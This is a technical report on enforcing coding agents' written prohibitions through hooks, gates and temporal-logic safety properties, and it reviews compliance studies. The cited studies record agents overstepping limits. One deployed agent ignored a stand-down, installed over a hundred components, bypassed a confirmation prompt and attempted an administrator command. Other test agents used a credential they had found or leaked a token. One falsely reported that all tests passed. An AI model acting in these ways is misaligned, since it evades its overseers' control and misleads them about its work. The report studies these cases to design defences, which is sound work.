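# Turning "must never appear" rules for coding agents into checkable safety properties

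## Coding agents, the harness around them, and the rules people write

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a programming task. Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Along with tasks, users give these agents standing rules about how to build the project, what style to write in, and what never to do. The prohibitions are written in plain English, such as "never run this command", "never commit a password" or "never let this file leave the machine". The model reads them along with the task, and the user relies on the model to follow them. The alternative is to restate a prohibition precisely enough for an ordinary program to check, and let that program stop the agent. How well this works depends on the rule and on how a coding agent operates.

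### The agent loop

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does that for it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes one such harness. It gathers the user's request, the standing instructions and the history so far, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to act, such as by reading a file or running a command. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

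Harnesses differ in the tools they give an agent. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness with eight tools. Seven do one thing each, such as editing a file or fetching a web page, and the eighth, `bash`, runs any shell command. Models that handle the shell well could work with `bash` alone, at lower cost. But `bash` makes an agent harder to restrict. A call to the file-reading tool names its file in a fixed field, whereas a `bash` call can contain any shell code, including a command that starts a script that does many other things. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that the agent wrote earlier and that runs `git commit`.

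A harness can check a model's request before executing it. Many harnesses let users add such a check as a hook, which is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point of the loop, for example before each tool call. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook against outdated software packages. If the agent asks to write a file that requests version 1.26.4 of NumPy, a numerical library, the hook looks up the public registry, finds that the latest release is 2.5.4, and blocks the write. The model receives the hook's message instead of the call's result, and it can try again with the right version number. The harness runs the hook every time, so the check doesn't depend on the model choosing to run it.

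Harnesses also run their own checks. The harness that Fan and colleagues built refuses any path outside the project folder and any edit to a file that the agent has not yet read, and it sorts each action into allow, ask or deny. It returns a refusal to the model as an observation, so the run continues. It checks Python files for syntax errors only after each edit has been applied, and appends any errors to the result.

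A run's trace is the ordered record of what happened in it: the tool calls, their arguments, their results, and finer detail where the operating system supplies it. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports any breach of a rule. A gate is a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect. The NumPy hook is a gate, but the syntax check is not, because it runs after the edit.

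### Instruction files and the prohibitions in them

Developers usually put standing rules in an instruction file, a text file that the agent reads from the project's repository (the folder that holds its code and history). AGENTS.md is an open format for such files, CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's file, and copilot-instructions.md is GitHub Copilot's. GitHub describes the Copilot files as extra context on how to understand a project and build, test and validate changes to it. The agent reads an instruction file as text, and nothing in it runs as code. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" for security rules because a developer who writes a rule there gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

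Most instruction files forbid something. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Of these, 26.3% had a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. Among the repositories with such instructions, 77.8% had at least one prohibition in them, which works out to about one in five of all the repositories in the census.

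Prohibitions average only 15.8% of a repository's directives, and plain imperatives are the most common form. About 74% of directives come without a reason, which makes it harder to work out later what a rule's author meant it to cover. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the statements, and it agreed with a human reviewer a little over 80% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

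Other studies' results are consistent with this but don't count prohibitions separately from requirements. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compares four file formats and reports sections of do-and-don't rules in 81.2% of files on average. Zheng and colleagues classified 64% of 2,116 statements from 64 popular projects as requiring, forbidding or putting a condition on an action.

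How do the prohibitions get there? The obvious story is that an agent does something maddening and its user adds a line beginning with "never". Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, offer some evidence on this. They collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects whose developers used AI code editors such as Cursor and Kiro, traced 1,540 changes to such rules, and surveyed 99 developers. In the survey, 77.78% said that correcting the AI's errors was among the things that prompted them to change their rules. (The resemblance to Zarzycki's 77.8% is a coincidence.)

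In the project histories, only 511 of the 1,540 changes had enough evidence to establish a reason. Of those 511, more than half extended the rules to new parts of a project or supplied background, and 32 (6.26%) were corrections. Among the corrections, 22 added a new rule, seven reworded an old one and three deleted one.

The 77.78% is a share of developers, and the study does not report what share of corrective edits add a prohibition. The closest figure is the 22 out of 32, which counts new rules of any kind. Cai and colleagues also treated a new negative constraint as one sign that a change was a correction, so any link in that figure between correcting an agent and forbidding it something is partly a result of how they identified corrections.

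Cai and colleagues attribute the gap between survey and histories to negativity bias, in which people remember the irritation of fixing an agent's mistakes better than they remember routine additions. The study's methods may explain the gap just as well. The survey let people tick every trigger that applied, so a developer who once added a "never" after a mishap counts in full, even if they made thirty other edits for other reasons. The study also had to set aside edits with a vague commit message and no related code change, which may have excluded many one-line prohibitions. Some prohibitions probably do follow a mishap, but nobody has measured how many.

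### Where a forbidden thing can appear

A "must never appear" requirement rules out a specific thing for an entire run. Anyone checking it has to know where to look, and with a coding agent there are three places.

One place is the text the agent writes to people: its answers, questions and closing summaries. Another is the files and commits it leaves behind (a commit is a saved set of changes, with a message describing them). OpenAI says that an agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits, and that the final message merely signals that the work is over. The third place is the agent's sequence of actions (commands, file reads and network requests), many of which don't change any file.

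Commit messages belong with the files because they stay in the project's history, even though people also read them. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages forbid crediting the AI there, which is a literal "must never appear" rule. Another 59 repositories require the credit. The same forbidden content can also appear in more than one place. An agent might put a password in a commit, quote it in a reply, or send it in a web request, and a rule about commits covers only the first.

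### Six rules

Six prohibitions span most of the range, and they keep their numbers from here on.

1. Never use `npm run compile`.
2. Never run tests if there are compilation errors.
3. No credential may appear in a commit.
4. Do not use another component's storage keys to change that component.
5. The contents of data/servers.csv must never reach an outside host.
6. No code that can delete user data without confirmation may appear.

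Rules 1, 2 and 4 come from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Sharma (2026) reproduces the file in *ContextCov*, which presents a system that turns such files into checks. Compiling means translating source code into a form that can run. VS Code's developers keep a process running that recompiles whatever has changed, so an agent that types `npm run compile` bypasses their workflow and may trigger an unnecessary full rebuild. Rule 2 forbids running tests while the code doesn't compile, because they would fail for reasons unrelated to the bug at hand and the agent might start patching symptoms. At other times, running tests is usually what one wants an agent to do, and the rule allows it.

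Rule 4 concerns the named keys under which each component of the editor stores its settings. An agent working on one component might discover that the terminal keeps its font size under `terminal.integrated.fontSize` and write to that key directly. The code would work, but it would tie the two components together in a way that reviewers find hard to spot. The instruction file asks for a proper interface between them instead. The original wording forbids using the keys "only to make changes to that component", so the programmer's purpose is part of the rule.

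Rule 3 is common. Yan, for example, quotes "Never commit secrets or tokens" from a real CLAUDE.md. A credential is anything that grants access, such as a password or a key. Once it is in a shared history, deleting it from the latest version of the file does not remove it from that history.

Rule 5 adapts an example from *Tether*, a system for monitoring agents (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026). The agent may read a company's inventory file for local checks. It may also upload harmless status reports to the site that must never receive the inventory. Neither reading nor uploading is wrong by itself.

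Rule 6 is an illustration, similar to "ask before deleting production data", which Yan gives as a typical security rule written in plain prose. Yan's rule restricts the agent's own actions, whereas Rule 6 restricts the code that the agent writes. Any deletion would happen later, when that code runs on a user's machine, where the harness doesn't monitor it.

Rules 1, 2 and 5 therefore concern actions, and rules 3, 4 and 6 concern files and commits. None of the six concerns the agent's replies to people. Developers do write such rules, mostly on format and tone, but these made up only about 3% of the rules that Cai and colleagues collected.

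In an instruction file, all six would look alike, each a short sentence with "never" or "no" in it. Yan shows that such similar rules can differ in whether built-in settings can enforce them. Claude Code has a setting that blocks exactly the command in "Do not run rails credentials". It has no setting for "Never commit secrets or tokens", because its settings match commands and file paths and do not read what is inside a commit, so a developer has to add a scanner. Among 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, only about 4% to 16% had a built-in control that covered the whole rule, depending on how strict the match had to be.

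That estimate leaves out hooks and any other added code, so it is far below what programs could do in principle. Zheng and colleagues, who counted rules of every kind, got a much higher figure. They found that 83% of rules concern something that software outside the model can observe, whether the contents of a file, a single command or a sequence of events. But a program that can observe something may still have to work out what it is. For example, a write to another component's storage key is visible in a source file, but the program must determine whose key it is and what the code is doing with it. Which of the six rules can a program check, and how much extra code, how many false alarms and how much blocked legitimate work would the checks involve?

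## How far agents obey a prohibition that is only written down

A line in an instruction file and a hook that refuses a command may express the same rule, but they work differently. The line is an instruction, meaning text that the model reads and that makes some behaviour likelier. The hook is a constraint, because it makes some behaviour impossible whatever the model has read. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. An instruction shifts those probabilities, and it doesn't normally bring any of them to zero. (The software that picks the next piece of text can exclude some words outright, but then that software is the constraint.)

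If the agent runs `npm run compile` despite Rule 1, the written instruction does not block the command. A hook that refuses every `bash` call containing that text blocks it every time, unless the agent hides the command in a script. The instruction also applies to needless rebuilds that the hook doesn't recognise, but it can't block them.

The literature often calls a written "do not" a negative constraint, but here it counts as an instruction like any other. If agents nearly always obeyed such instructions, there would be little reason to build constraints as well, so it matters how often they do.

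### Compliance in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories with the instruction files in force at the time. A language model picked out 6,552 explicit, concrete instructions that should leave evidence in the files. For each instruction, another model wrote ten candidate scripts that give a yes-or-no answer on whether a commit complied. It also invented ten pairs of commits to test the scripts, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers kept a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another of the ten scripts largely agreed with it. This left them with scripts for 4,123 instructions, or 62.9%.

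About half of those instructions applied to file types that no commit touched, which left 2,053. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed most instructions either every time (54.4%) or never (37.3%), and only 8.3% some of the time.

Some of this split comes from small samples. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and an instruction with just one can only score 0% or 100%. Still, among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other. A developer who finds that the agent obeys a few rules has therefore learned little about whether it obeys the rest.

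The 59.8% figure is rough. Voria and colleagues read 94 of the scripts and judged 67 of them (71.3%) correct. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction file, such as a specific file name, as an exact requirement, which makes agents look less obedient than they are. Most scripts also report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check, which makes agents look more obedient. And because the scripts checked whole files and not just the changed lines, they could count existing violations against an agent. Voria and colleagues could not tell whether these errors make agents look more or less obedient overall.

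The sample mixes requirements with prohibitions and includes only instructions that leave a mark in a commit. This excludes "Run the linter" (a linter is a program that checks code for style faults and likely mistakes). It would also exclude Rules 1, 2 and 5, which concern actions.

Agents always followed some of the instructions, but Voria and colleagues had no way to see whether the agents would have done the same without them. An agent told to use a naming style that the project already uses throughout would probably have used it anyway.

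Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate obedience from coincidence. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the places where an agent reads instructions, such as the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions. They scored 256 distinct rules one at a time. They also marked the rules that go against what models do by default, partly by running tasks again with the rule left out. Over all rules, the models complied 72.1% to 85.9% of the time. On rules that opposed their defaults, the range was 66.1% to 78.6%, and every model did worse on these, by between 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points. (Another language model took part in most of the verdicts, so small differences between models mean little.)

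The lower range is the better guide to prohibitions, because a developer has little reason to forbid what the agent would never do. It suggests that the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, broke such rules between a fifth and a third of the time when a task gave them the opportunity. But each task had dozens of rules, and an agent given one short prohibition may do better.

### Prohibitions that get in the way of the task

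Some open-source projects ban contributions written by AI. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents obey such bans and three other kinds of project rule. They built 106 test cases from real bug reports in 49 repositories. In each case, they asked an agent to fix the bug and prepare its change for submission, with the project's rules in the files where contributors normally find them. Depending on the project, the rules required the agent to refuse to contribute, disclose that an AI did the work, run certain checks first, or leave a particular step to a human.

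Four agents took part, and the table gives the lowest and highest rate of compliance among them.

| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

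Yang and colleagues counted a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because of the ban. This was sensible because GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, and in every one it had simply failed at the task or given up.

Unaided, no agent refused in any of 118 valid runs, and none handed off its step in 37. One reason is that the agents rarely looked at the rules: across all four kinds of rule, they opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because when Yang and colleagues copied the ban word for word into a file that the agents load automatically, three agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. In the last condition, the agent received a message after it had finished, with the clause it had broken and a request to put things right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases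 and GPT-5.5 in none. The paper's abstract slightly overstates these results by claiming that agents never refuse under any condition. With about 30 runs per agent, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and the handoff figures rest on nine or ten runs each.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add something to their work but resist instructions to undo it. They suggest that training may cause this if it never rewards a model for stopping.

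These bans are unusually hard to obey, however, because a third party's rule requires the agent to refuse what its user has just asked for. None of the six rules requires this. An agent can fix a bug in VS Code, for example, without ever typing `npm run compile`. The difference may also explain an apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, who report that failures concentrate on rules that demand action, whereas agents in this benchmark did worst on rules of restraint. An agent can obey a ban on a side step by leaving that step out, but if the rule forbids the task itself, an agent that leaves it out appears to have failed.

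An ordinary prohibition can still become an obstacle partway through a task. In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, Cuadros and Maiga (2026) describe an incident at a university lab that used several AI agents. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a developer tool. The lab's principal investigator decided against it, and an oversight agent told the main agent to "stand down". The main agent acknowledged the message.

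Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a discussion of the same tool, asked the agent for any insights, then wrote "continué", meaning roughly "keep talking". The agent took this as approval. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 components, overwritten the registry of the ones it already had, installed a package system-wide, and tried a command that needs administrator rights.

The agent's guidelines included instructions both to ask first about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". In Cuadros and Maiga's interpretation, a general directive outweighed a specific prohibition after the forwarded text made the directive more salient. They add that they can't isolate a cause from one case, and they don't treat the agent's later account of its reasons as proof of what happened inside the model.

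The logs are better evidence of what stopped the agent. The written stand-down did not, although the agent had acknowledged it the same day. The installer's confirmation prompt only delayed the agent, which ran the command again with an option that answers "yes" automatically. The operating system blocked the administrator command because the agent lacked permission. The investigator then noticed and told the agent in writing to stop, and it did so immediately.

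### Whether "do not" helps or backfires

One large experiment seems to support written prohibitions. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real GitHub issues, and varied the instruction file. In one part, they removed one rule at a time from a file of 18 rules, using 35 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time.

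Removing any one of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points. These prohibited refactoring unrelated code (restructuring it without changing what it does), installing new dependencies, and modifying unrelated files. Removing any one of four other rules raised the success rate by more than five points, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style. Removing any one of the remaining 11 rules made little difference.

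But Zhang and colleagues counted a fix as successful if it passed the project's tests. They did not measure whether the agent obeyed the rules, so an agent could install a forbidden package and still succeed. The results may be a reason to write prohibitions, but they don't show how often the agent obeys them.

These results are also weak evidence about success. Only the rule against unrelated refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself, and that effect would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. Two other prohibitions in the file were among the 11 rules that made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent each rule alone, the rule against installing dependencies was among the worst. With it, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it normally solved, compared with about two expected by chance. In a separate comparison, files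 of randomly chosen rules raised the success rate from 50.0% to 63.8%, exactly as much as carefully chosen rules did. If the benefit came from the agent following the rules, one would expect the choice of rules to matter more.

A worry in the other direction is that naming a forbidden thing puts it in the model's mind, so to speak, and makes it likelier. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Rana wrote 2,500 prompts that each have an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. For each prompt, Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. Over 40,000 sampled answers, the chance of a violation followed the curve

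p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This gives a violation rate of about 5% for a word that the model would almost never have used (P₀ near 0) and about 45% for a word that it would almost certainly have used (P₀ near 1). Rana observed rates of 5% and 44% at the two ends. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Naming the word sometimes backfired by raising its probability. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. In most failures, though, the instruction either lowered the probability too little or barely changed it. Among words with P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction cut the probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by only 0.19 when it did not. Some of that gap is true by definition, since a failure is a case in which the word stayed likely. Rana traced the difference to the last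 six of the model's 28 layers, where some components push towards the forbidden word and others push against it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They report that "do not mention X" can make X more probable, especially when text on a related subject follows the instruction. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long filler text, so part of the effect may come from the model having just seen the word rather than from the prohibition.

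Neither study tested coding agents, so the results don't show that writing `npm run compile` in a prohibition makes Claude Code more likely to run it. The relation with P₀ probably does carry over to coding agents. A prohibition is weakest where it forbids what the model would otherwise do, and Huang and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in much stronger models.

### A rules file tested beside a gate

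In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a written rule directly with a gate. Four agents worked on small programs that Dhuri had built, with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri scored their work with tests hidden from the agents.

Three of the agents also faced four situations designed to tempt them to cross a boundary. In the first, a web service refused the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have accepted it. In the second, the agent's own credential did not work, and the project contained a more powerful one and instructions for a destructive administrator command. In the third, the project contained an instruction to send the agent's access token to a certain address. In the fourth, the agent encountered a recommendation to install a package that Dhuri had invented. For these tests, the rules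 file contained an extra line about the boundary in question.

Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts and, for the three situations that involved web requests, placed a gate in front of the service. The gate checked each request against a fixed list, without using a model, and blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. In all five steps, the agent was OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The gate blocked all 11 requests, seven of which came from a single run in which OpenCode kept trying different types of request.

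Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but because of an error in the run script, the no-file and rules-file groups met these three situations only with the gate in place. The results therefore don't show how often agents with the rules file would have broken the prohibition without it. The only group run without a gate had the neutral file, and the forbidden request reached the service in 7 of its 45 runs. Each group also had only 15 runs per situation, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for drawing any conclusion, so the difference between three attempts and two is no evidence either way about whether the file works. Dhuri also notes that the gate's perfect record came in situations where every forbidden request could be listed beforehand.

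The file, which forbade using credentials not given for the task, may have changed OpenCode's behavior. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the powerful credential it had found. In the five runs with the file, it tried to do so once, and the gate blocked the attempt.

The rules file had a much larger effect on ordinary work, where it lowered the share of hidden tests passed by Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents moved by less than 2.5 points. One line in the file required any operation that might be retried to demand a unique key from the caller, so that a repeated request takes effect only once. Another told the agent to implement exactly what each task asks. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations where the task had not mentioned it, so Dhuri's tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the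 file, Codex CLI passed its own tests and reported the task complete with all tests passing, but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

This was a defensible reading, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. The other three agents were given the same file and put the task first. A written rule can fail because an agent obeys it too strictly or not strictly enough, and which of these happens may depend on the agent. A gate with a fixed list treats a given request the same way whichever agent sends it.

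### Rare violations over many actions

Dhuri's results also support an objection to this caution, which is that the strongest agents may now behave well enough that a constraint would rarely need to block anything. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, neither crossed a line nor tried to in any of its 60 runs in the tempting situations. Codex CLI did so in two of its 60, once by sending its token to the planted address and once by adding the invented package, and neither of those runs had the rules file.

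Sixty clean runs are weaker evidence than they appear. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent trials, one can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. For 60 runs that is 5%. And a rate that would look excellent in any of these studies can still be too high, because agents take so many actions. If each action has a probability p of breaking a rule, independently of the others, then over n actions

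P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 100 actions it is about 9.5%. The 0.1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. In Dhuri's small programming tasks, agents made roughly 13 tool calls per step, so 1,000 actions is about 75 such steps, which a busy team could get through quickly.

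To bring the chance of a violation in 1,000 actions down to 1%, p would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the same rule of thumb, confirming that rate would take about 300,000 independent actions without a violation. None of the studies above comes near that number. This matters a great deal for Rule 3, because one credential in a shared history is enough to do the damage, but hardly at all for Rule 1, where a stray `npm run compile` only wastes some time.

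An agent's actions are not independent and equally likely to break a rule, as the formula assumes. Most actions give no occasion to break a particular rule (reading a file cannot leak a password into a commit), so n should count only the occasions. Violations also come in clusters. Voria and colleagues found that agents tend to follow a given instruction always or never. The 11 mistaken reports from Codex CLI came from only four programs, because later steps built on the first error. In the lab incident, each failed installation led to a more drastic attempt.

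If violations cluster in a few projects, a given project can be much less likely to have any, even though the average rate is the same. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 1,000 projects, and it breaks the rule with every action in one project and never in the other 999. The average is still 0.1% per action, but the chance that a given project has at least one violation is 0.1%, compared with 63% if violations were independent. In general, if each of n actions has probability p of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation is between p and np (or 1, if np is larger), depending on how the actions are linked. The expected number of violations is np in every case.

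Clustering is fairly good news for someone with a single project, because a rule that the agent ignores will probably show up as ignored early on, even in a short trial. A company that runs the same agent on 1,000 unrelated projects can't rely on a short trial in this way. If each project has a 0.1% chance of being one where the agent ignores the rule, the chance of at least one such project is again 63%, and a trial on a handful of the others would not reveal it.

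## What a safety property is, and which prohibitions are one

Before a program can enforce a prohibition, someone has to define exactly which runs violate it. Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s, starting with programs that run several processes at once. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, sorted requirements into two kinds. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". In Lamport's main example, a buffer holds a fixed number of messages, and one safety property is that no process ever adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates when its input is correct. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

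The wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether it is a safety property. All six rules sound like safety properties, but a rule can say "never" and still require the agent to do something, as "Never leave code untested" does. The definition therefore has to start from the agent's runs.

### Bad prefixes

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and extends a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. For a coding agent, the sequence is the trace, and a finished run can be extended with steps in which nothing happens. A property is the set of traces that a requirement allows, and an agent has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Rule 1, for example, is the set of all traces in which `npm run compile` never occurs.

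A prefix is any initial part of a trace. A bad prefix for a property P is a finite prefix after which P is broken whatever follows, so every trace that begins with it lies outside P. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix. Writing σ for a trace and σ[..i] for its first i steps:

P is a safety property if, for every σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

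Suppose the agent types `npm run compile` at step 40. The first 40 steps are then a bad prefix for Rule 1, because nothing the agent does afterwards can put the trace back in the set. Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable" in this sense. The harm may be easy to undo, as it is here, but the run has still broken the rule. The definition also implies that the violation happens at an identifiable point, so a program reading the trace can report it there.

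A liveness property P has no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite prefix α has some continuation τ for which ατ ∈ P. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is a liveness property. An agent that has gone 1,000 steps without running them could still run them at step 1,001, so no observer can declare a violation while the run might continue.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the same definition to agents that use tools, where each step is an action and its arguments. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must send nothing after the user revokes its access. The shortest bad prefixes end with the first message sent after the revocation, so a gate would have to stop that message.

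Safety properties don't require an agent to be useful. An agent that makes no tool calls and writes nothing obeys all six rules. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that removing some of an agent's possible runs, or even all of them, cannot make it violate a safety property.

### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "edit nothing until the user approves a plan, and do get a plan approved" combines a safety property (no edit comes before approval) with a liveness property (approval eventually comes). A run with an edit before approval has a bad prefix, but a run that goes on forever with no edits and no approval violates the requirement without having one.

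Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split in this way, as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument also works with prefixes alone. For any property P, let P̄ be the set of traces that contain no bad prefix for P. P̄ is a safety property that includes all of P. It may also include traces that violate P without having a bad prefix, such as the endless wait for approval. Let the liveness property L be the set of all traces except those. Then P̄ ∩ L = P.

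It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, the prefix is bad, so all its continuations are outside P̄, and L includes everything outside P̄.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the safety part is useful. "The agent eventually runs the tests" has no bad prefixes, so P̄ is the set of all traces and a checker could never find a violation. The split also isn't unique. Alpern and Schneider show that, as long as there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. A careless split could therefore turn a rule with many bad prefixes into two parts that no monitor can ever report as broken.

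The intersection of safety properties is also a safety property. So if each prohibition in an instruction file is a safety property, the whole list is too, and a separate program can check each prohibition.

### One step or the whole history

Invariants are the easiest safety properties to check. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state, so a checker can examine each state separately. If each step of the trace counts as a state, Rule 1 is an invariant, because a checker can tell whether a step runs `npm run compile` from that step alone.

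Rule 2 is different, because the command that runs the tests looks the same whether or not the code compiles. Sistla and colleagues show this problem with the inventory file from Rule 5. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. A monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second, but it can't tell them apart by reading the command.

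Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,361 rules from instruction files by what a checker would have to see. It would need the contents of a file for 38% of the rules, a single event such as a command for 29%, and a history of several events for 16%. The other 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or tone. Rules that need history were a minority, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. Not all of these rules are safety properties. Some, like "if you change specs, also update the SDK", oblige the agent to do something later.

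Whether a safety property is an invariant depends on what the state includes. Lamport's proof about the buffer adds two fictitious variables, which count the messages put in and taken out. With them, "no process overfills the buffer" becomes a condition on a single state: the difference between the counts is no greater than the buffer's capacity. Sistla and colleagues similarly keep a sensitivity label for every file and update it whenever the agent copies one. For Rule 2, one could keep a flag that is set at each edit and cleared at each successful build, and forbid tests while it is set. A program still has to read every step to keep the flag correct. A security automaton, a simple machine that updates its state as it reads a trace, can do this.

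### Temporal logic, one operator at a time

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. This report uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one trace at a time. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, yes-or-no facts about a single step, such as `test` for "this step runs the tests". A labelling function, which may be an ordinary program or a model, determines which propositions hold at each step. Formulas combine propositions using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and operators that refer to other steps.

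"Always" has the symbol G, for "globally". G φ holds at a step if φ holds there and at every later step. Rule 1 is

G ¬compile

where `compile` means that the step runs `npm run compile`. Unless a formula is evaluated elsewhere, it applies to the first step, so this one covers the whole run.

"Eventually" is written F, for "finally". F φ holds if φ holds at the current step or a later one. F test is the liveness property from above. Negation links the two operators, so G ¬compile means the same as ¬F compile.

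"Until" has the symbol U. φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before then. The approval requirement is ¬edit U approved. There is also a "weak until", W, which doesn't require ψ ever to happen: φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. This gives the theorem's split for the approval example in one line:

¬edit U approved = (¬edit W approved) ∧ F approved.

The remaining two operators concern the past. "Once", O φ, holds if φ holds at the current step or held at an earlier one. "Since", φ S ψ, holds if ψ holds at the current step, or if ψ held at an earlier step and φ has held at every step since, including the current one. Both definitions count the current step, a convention that *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) also adopts. *MENTOR* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, also uses O for "once", while *Reelay* (2026), a general monitoring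 tool, uses P.

Past operators suit prohibitions because whether they hold at a step depends only on what has happened so far. If φ contains only past operators, G φ is always a safety property. If φ fails at step i, no continuation can change the first i steps, so they form a bad prefix. In the other direction, *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) cites a theorem that every safety property expressible in LTL can also be stated as a formula that must hold on each finite prefix of the trace.

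### Rule 2 as a formula

With "since", Rule 2 becomes

G(test → (¬edit S build_ok)).

In words, tests run only if nothing was edited since the last successful build. Here is a short run that breaks it.

| Step | What happens | ¬edit S build_ok | Rule 2 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits a file | false | kept |
| 2 | The code compiles without errors | true | kept |
| 3 | The agent runs the tests | true | kept |
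| 4 | The agent edits a file | false | kept |
| 5 | The agent runs the tests | false | broken |

The five steps together are a bad prefix, and the first four are not, since the agent could have waited for another successful build.

The formula differs slightly from the English rule. "Never run tests if there are compilation errors" forbids tests when errors exist, while the formula forbids them when the trace has no evidence that errors are absent. An agent that corrects a typo in the README and then runs the tests violates the formula, even though the edit didn't affect whether the code compiles. This is an over-approximation, which treats everything that might be forbidden as forbidden and so produces some false alarms. The formula can also miss violations. Switching branches can introduce compilation errors, and the formula catches that only if the labelling function counts the switch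 as an edit.

The start of a run needs a decision of its own. If the agent's very first action is to run the tests, no successful build has occurred in the trace and the formula forbids it. That is sensible if users often hand over broken code, and a nuisance if they don't. A "weak since" solves the problem by also accepting runs with no edit so far:

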